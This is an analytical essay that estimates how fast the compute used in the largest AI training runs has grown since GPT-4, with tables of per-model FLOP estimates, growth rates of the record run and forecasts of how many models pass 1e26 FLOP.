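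In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, Anthropic proposes compute allocation as one of three measures of how fast the field is moving. In the week of July 13–20, about 12% of the company's R&D compute went to research led by AI and about 6% to safety work, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These percentages don't show how much compute went to serving customers, which isn't part of R&D.

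### Serving customers

Anthropic's reported finances suggest that serving took about 40% of its compute spending in 2025. The company reportedly spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research. Epoch AI infers that it spent another $2.7 billion on serving, based on reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, meaning that 40% of revenue was left after the cost of serving.

Serving's share of Anthropic's compute spending has probably risen since 2025. By May 2026, the company's revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year, or about $11 billion a quarter, and its compute spending for the second quarter was expected to be about $6 billion. At the 2025 margin, serving alone would have cost $6.8 billion, more than all of that spending, so the margin must have improved. Even at a 70% margin, serving would have cost $3.4 billion, more than half of the total.

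Better hardware and software offset some of this demand. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6x. But Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. As long as customers would buy more tokens than a company can serve, the company loses sales for each chip it reserves for a training run.

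xAI had the opposite problem, with a large fleet and few customers for its models. It agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. A competitor now uses the site where xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4.

### How fast company compute is growing

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x, according to You. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

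Chips deliver more compute per dollar over time, so compute can grow faster than spending. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is growth of roughly 4x a year. Epoch AI estimated these figures from the power capacity OpenAI disclosed. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud bills is almost the same for 2025 and somewhat higher for 2024.

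A company's final training runs would grow as fast as its fleet of chips if they used a constant share of its compute, but that share has varied widely, as OpenAI's smaller run for GPT-5 shows. A growing fleet still makes it easier to find chips for a large run without cutting back on serving users.

Neither company can outgrow the rest of the industry indefinitely. At the end of 2025, the two together used about 15–20% of the world's AI computing power. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their combined computing power starts at 20% of the world's total and grows 4x a year while the total grows 3x. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production, unless the industry more than doubled its investment every year. That investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

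### Using every chip for one job

Even if a company stopped all its other work, it would find it hard to use all its chips for one run, because a single fault can hold up the whole job. If each chip failed on average once in five years, a job on 10,000 chips would be interrupted about every four hours, a job on 100,000 about every 26 minutes, and a job on 400,000 about every 7 minutes.

If each interruption took ten minutes to fix, the largest job would hardly progress, but with recovery as fast as Google's during the Gemini 2.5 run, it would lose little of its time. Faults are therefore mostly an engineering problem, though other companies may need a few attempts to solve it, judging by the slow start of GPT-4.5.

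Chips at different sites are harder to combine in one training run. Epoch AI calls training across several campuses uncommon and warns that a company may not use even a single data centre as one cluster. Google has trained Gemini models across more than one site, but most of a large company's chips are spread over sites that it did not build to work together. New Carlisle, for example, held less than half of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025.

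Reinforcement learning (RL) also lowers the maximum compute of a run, because its utilisation is lower. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for RL, although the simulation in their appendix uses only 1–10% for RL. If a developer split 90 days on Colossus 2 equally between pretraining at 40% and RL at 10%, the run would total 2.2e27 FLOP, compared with 3.6e27 for 90 days of pretraining alone.

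Newer racks such as the GB200 NVL72 should reduce this loss but not eliminate it. RL depends less than pretraining on having one huge site, because copies of the model can attempt tasks independently in different data centres and send back the results. A developer that relies heavily on RL can therefore use parts of its fleet that would be of little use for pretraining.

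## The runs compared with the trend

Grok 3 is the only recent run that was clearly on the trend line drawn from GPT-4. Grok 4 was at or slightly below the line's lower edge, and GPT-6 Astra was about 3 to 6 times below the line. The compute used in the largest run to date has grown about 3x a year since GPT-4, and probably less than 2x a year since Grok 4, compared with the long-run trend of 4–5x.

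### Estimates for each model

The trend line starts at GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP in March 2023 and grows 4x or 5x a year. The last column of the table divides the trend's compute by the run's, so 1 means the run was on the trend and 10 means it used a tenth of the trend's compute. The ranges in that column cover both growth rates and the full range of estimates for each model. High confidence means the estimate is probably within about 1.5x of the truth, medium within 3x, and low within 5x at best.

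| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Line at 4x | Line at 5x | Line ÷ run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | Medium | 5.8e25 | 6.8e25 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 1.6e25 | Low | 7.6e25 | 9.3e25 | 4.7–5.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6e25 | Low | 8.1e25 | 1.0e26 | 5.1–6.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8e25 | Low | 1.1e26 | 1.4e26 | 2.8–3.6 |
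| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6e25 | Low | 1.2e26 | 1.6e26 | 3.4–4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | High | 1.4e26 | 1.9e26 | 3.6–4.9 |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | 3.0e25 | Low | 1.5e26 | 2.1e26 | 5.0–6.9 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.1e26–4.6e26 | Medium | 3.0e26 | 4.7e26 | 0.7–1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4e25 | Low | 3.1e26 | 4.9e26 | 9–14 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4e25–3.1e26 | Low | 3.2e26 | 4.9e26 | 1.0–7.7 |
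| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 4.1e24 | High | 3.7e26 | 5.8e26 | 90–140 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 2.2e24 | High | 3.7e26 | 5.8e26 | 170–260 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 (preview) | 5.2e25 | High | 3.7e26 | 5.8e26 | 7–11 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | Low | 4.4e26 | 7.1e26 | 2.9–4.8 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3.7e26–6.2e26 | Medium | 5.2e26 | 8.8e26 | 0.8–2.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | probably under 3.1e26 | Low | 5.9e26 | 1.0e27 | over 1.9 |
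| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1.7e26–3.2e26 | Low | 8.7e26 | 1.6e27 | 2.7–9.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | about 3e26 | Low | 1.9e27 | 4.0e27 | 6–13 |
| Most 2026 Claude models | taken as mid-2026 | under 1e26 | High (disclosed limit) | 2.0e27 | 4.2e27 | over 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 1e27 | Low | 2.6e27 | 5.6e27 | 2.6–5.6 |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 5.5e24–1.0e25 | Low | 3.0e27 | 6.8e27 | 300–1,200 |

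The figures for Llama 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark Open cover pretraining only. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 4 and GPT-5.6 Sol are missing because no one has published a usable estimate for them.

The result for Behemoth is among the most reliable, because Meta disclosed the model's size. Its token count is uncertain, but any count from Maverick's to Scout's would put the run between 5 and 15 times below the line. The result for GPT-4.5 is among the least reliable. The run was on the 4x line if OpenAI used 100,000 H100s for 90 days, but almost eight times below the 5x line if Epoch's benchmark-based figure is right.

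The gap for the Claude models depends on their release dates. A model that used exactly 1e26 FLOP would have been 10 to 19 times below the trend line at the start of January 2026 and at least 20 times below it from late June. The five Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai were about 75 to 360 times below the line when they came out.

Most of these models would be below the line even if the trend had continued, because the line starts from a record run. Comparing only record runs with the line is a fairer test.

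### How fast the record has grown

By these estimates, the record passed from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Grok 3, Grok 4 and then GPT-6 Astra. Astra came out 3.47 years after GPT-4, so the yearly growth factor between them is

(1e27 ÷ 2.1e25)^(1 ÷ 3.47) ≈ 3.0

A line fitted through all five record runs gives growth of 3.2x to 3.3x a year, depending on the estimate for Grok 3. Compute grew 4.0x to 4.9x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 3, in line with the trend, but only 1.8x a year from Grok 4 to Astra. That last figure uses Epoch's estimate of 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4, and the other estimates give between 1.5x and 2.4x.

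Growth rates over such short periods are sensitive to errors in the compute estimates. Only 14 months separate Grok 4 from Astra, so if Astra used twice as much compute as estimated, the rate rises from 1.8x to 3.3x a year. If it used half as much, there was no growth.

The record also moves in jumps, and it has fallen far behind the trend line before. Just before Grok 3's launch, the record was still Gemini Ultra's 5.0e25 FLOP. The trend line was 6 to 9 times higher, and xAI closed that gap with a single run. Just before Astra's release, the trend line was 5 to 11 times higher than the record, then held by Grok 4. Astra halved the gap, but by early December 2026 the trend line had risen to between 3.7 and 8.5 times Astra's compute.

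### What could change the result

| Change in assumptions | Growth of the record run per year |
|---|---|
| None (GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra) | 3.0x |
| Start from GPT-3 (May 2020) | 3.6x |
| Start from Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 3.0x |
| GPT-4 took half as much compute, or Astra twice as much | 3.7x |
| GPT-4 took twice as much compute, or Astra half as much | 2.5x |
| A secret run of 2e27 FLOP existed by December 2026 | 3.4x |

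None of these changes brings growth up to 4x. That would require Astra to have used 2.6e27 FLOP, or a combination of smaller errors in the same direction.

Astra's figure therefore matters most, but its origin is still unclear. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) also attributes it to Epoch, but does not give the inputs.

The hardware is better documented. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports a post in which Nvidia's chief executive said the run used 100,000 or more Grace Blackwell chips. The article calls them server racks, but 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million chips. It also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling Astra "the first run that we’ve trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", so both the site and the number of chips were new.

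At 40% utilisation, 100,000 GB200s would need about 300 days to reach the 4x line of 2.6e27 FLOP in a 16-bit format, or about 150 days in an 8-bit format. The first half of OpenAI's Abilene site was complete about 250 days before Astra's release, so an 8-bit run could have reached the 4x line with only about 100 days left for everything else. That many chips could not have reached the 5x line in time, since they would have needed about 330 days even in an 8-bit format.

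Most other ways of counting compute give a lower growth rate. If OpenAI trained Astra with 8-bit operations, half of its FLOP came from the switch from 16-bit, and growth since GPT-4 in 16-bit terms was 2.5x a year. Leaving out reinforcement learning (RL) gives the same rate if RL accounted for half of Astra's compute. If xAI reused Grok 3's base model for Grok 4, counting only new training would remove Grok 4 from the list of records. The record would then have grown 1.7x to 2.1x a year from Grok 3 to Astra.

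The comparison also depends on which trend is used. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* estimates that the raw compute of the leading training systems has grown 12x every two years since 2022, or about 3.5x a year. Growth at that rate from GPT-4 would reach 1.6e27 FLOP in September 2026, only 1.6 times the estimate for Astra. Because Astra's estimate is uncertain, this gap does not clearly show a shortfall. The record run may therefore have kept up with the hardware available for training while falling behind the older trend in training compute, which also depended on runs getting longer.

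### Larger runs that outsiders may have missed

Several models may have had larger training runs. The published pretraining losses cover an unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026 and, as 机器之心 reports, three internal Anthropic models dated August, September and November. The companies did not disclose the training compute for any of them.

A run in early December would have needed between 3.7e27 and 8.5e27 FLOP to be on the trend line. Epoch AI's dashboard now lists Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the 1.16 million implied by its comparison with Huawei's Horinger site. With 1.5 million, 90 days of 16-bit training on the entire site at 40% utilisation would deliver 4.6e27 FLOP. That is enough for the 4x line, but the site reached this size too recently to have finished such a run.

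Google is a more plausible candidate. It could have used at most 2.9e27 to 5.8e27 FLOP in 100 days at one data centre. That much would put Gemini 4 on the line, but there is no evidence that Google trained it on that many chips. A secret run somewhat larger than Astra's is quite possible, but one on the 5x line is unlikely because it would have needed more hardware than any known site could supply in time.

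The next runs may not close the gap either. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov expects Anthropic's run of about 1.5e27 FLOP to start in January 2027. If the model came out that July, it would be 5 to 14 times below the line. OpenAI has more room to grow, since PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. A run as long as Astra's on four times as many chips would use 4e27 FLOP. If the model came out exactly a year after Astra, compute would have grown 4x, but the model would still be 2.6 times below the 4x line.

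### The record, the ten largest runs and the best models

The record run can slow down while the group behind it keeps growing, and the best-performing models need not belong to either group.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Record run | March 2023 to September 2026 | 3.0x |
| Ten largest runs to date | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | about 3x |
| Most of the best-performing models | March 2023 to September 2025 | under 1.6x |
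| Epoch's trend for frontier language models | since 2020 | 5x |

The rate for the ten largest runs comes from Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP. In mid-2024, the ten largest models with an estimate had a geometric mean of about 2.1e25 FLOP. A year later the mean was 6.4e25, or 7.1e25 if GPT-4.5 took 2.1e26 FLOP. The calculation leaves out o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which Epoch gives no figure. It can't be extended to late 2026, because too few of the ten largest models now have estimates.

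Epoch fits its 5x trend to a different group, all language models published since 2020 that were among the five largest at the time. A trend fitted over so many years responds slowly to recent changes. If training compute grew 5x a year for five years and then 2x in the sixth, average growth would still be 4.3x a year, inside Epoch's interval of 4x to 6x. The 5x trend is therefore compatible with a marked slowdown since 2025.

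Among the best-performing models, compute had grown slowly for longer. In September 2025, Epoch AI observed that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years since GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. A threefold increase over that time is less than 1.6x a year. Epoch says this differs from its trend of 5x a year because the models trained with the most compute are not always the best. Behemoth, for example, did not clearly outperform rival models.

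GPT-4.5 and o3 show this within one company. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes, o3 scored higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's capability index despite its weaker base model. Epoch estimates that o3 also used less compute.

Slower growth in training compute did not slow the improvement in capabilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The dashboard shows an increase of 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

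The pattern may have begun to change in 2026. A leading Claude model at the 1e26 limit in mid-2026 would have used 4.8 times GPT-4's compute, which is still growth of only 1.6x a year. But if the guess of 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5 is right, growth was 2.3x a year, and Astra's compute works out to 3.0x a year. Astra was both the record run and one of the best models of its time. OpenAI reported that it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, although Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering on Epoch's index.

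### Compute as a substitute for better methods

Some researchers argue that xAI and Meta used so much compute for Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B because their methods were less efficient than those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If so, Grok 3's place on the trend line shows how much hardware xAI was willing to use, but not how much compute a leading model needed at the time.

One analysis found that the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 58x a year as a weighted average, with a median of 16x. A critic objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B drove the result, since any later model would look very efficient next to a wasteful one. When the analyst removed both models, the average dropped to 44x but the median stayed at 16x. Both models had also been close to the trend for their level of capability. The critic accepted that the objection was wrong as stated, but noted that 58x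 to 44x is a large change for two data points.

The reply is convincing about the analysis but less so about the two models. The analyst acknowledged that the data left out closed models without good compute estimates. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly used less compute, so including it could make Grok 3 look inefficient after all. Maverick's base model, released nine months after Llama 3.1 405B's, also matched it with a seventeenth of the training compute, although Maverick was distilled from Behemoth.

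Leaving xAI out changes the timing of the record's growth more than its overall rate. If GPT-4.5 took 2.1e26 FLOP, growth was 3.2x a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and 2.8x from GPT-4.5 to Astra. If so, there was no sharp slowdown in 2025. Developers other than xAI had been growing their largest runs by about 3x a year all along, and xAI briefly exceeded that pace by devoting most of a new cluster to a single model. This conclusion depends on the GPT-4.5 estimate, because growth is not steady with Epoch's lower figure.

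### Forecasts of the number of large models

A trend in training compute also implies how many models should pass a given threshold, which matters for laws that use compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 1e26 FLOP would rise from about 10 at the start of 2026 to about 30 at the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For the start of 2027, its conservative scenario gave about 10 models and its aggressive scenario about 80.

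The projection first estimates the compute of each year's largest run from spending, chip prices and run length. In the median scenario, that compute grows 4.6x a year. The projection then places the year's other models below that run, based on how compute was distributed across models from 2010 to 2024, and counts how many exceed the threshold. Models that share a pretraining run, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, count as one.

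By the same rule, the models that outsiders can identify in early December 2026 fall into these groups:

| Evidence for more than 1e26 FLOP | Training runs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate supported by known hardware | Grok 3, GPT-6 Astra, and Grok 4 if it had a new base | 2–3 |
| Probable | GPT-4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 4, one Mythos or Fable base | 6–7 |
| Possible | Claude Opus 4, Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 | 11–12 |

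Even the generous count is less than half of Epoch's median projection and close to its conservative one. Secrecy explains some of the shortfall, since Epoch's projection covers only models whose compute can be estimated, and developers now reveal less. But secrecy can also keep outsiders from knowing that a run was small. Before December 2026, an outsider could reasonably have added most of that year's Claude models to the list, but Anthropic has since ruled most of them out.

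The slower growth of the record run probably explains more. If the largest run grew 4.6x a year from Epoch's estimate for Grok 3, it would reach about 8e27 FLOP by the end of 2026, and a model could pass 1e26 with little more than 1% of that. With Astra as the record at about 1e27, a model needs about a tenth of the largest run's compute to pass 1e26. Epoch's median scenario has only about seven new models in 2026 with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, compared with the roughly 20 new models above 1e26 that it projected for the year. Epoch also projected that models would pass 1e27 FLOP about a year after the first passed 1e26. Astra came out 18 months after Grok 3 and, by the Times' figure, was still just short of 1e27.

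In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast 45 to 148 models above 1e26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. They counted two in April 2025. If the count grew at a constant percentage rate from two to 81, it would be about 10 by now, or 8 to 13 across their forecast range. That is much closer to the number of identified runs than Epoch's median is. Their forecast may not follow a constant rate, though, and reaching their median would still take about 70 more models in two years.

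Kumar and Manning also expected 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. For 2026, the table has only three probable cases and four more possible ones. The true number may be higher. Until September, Grok 4 was the largest run, so the cut-off was about 5e25 FLOP, and several Claude models could have passed that without exceeding Anthropic's limit.

Epoch's conservative scenario came closest to the actual runs, but for the wrong reason. In that scenario, disappointing progress would make investment in the largest clusters level off, leaving only one or two developers at the frontier. In fact, progress sped up and companies spent far more on compute than before, but they used most of it for experiments and for serving customers.
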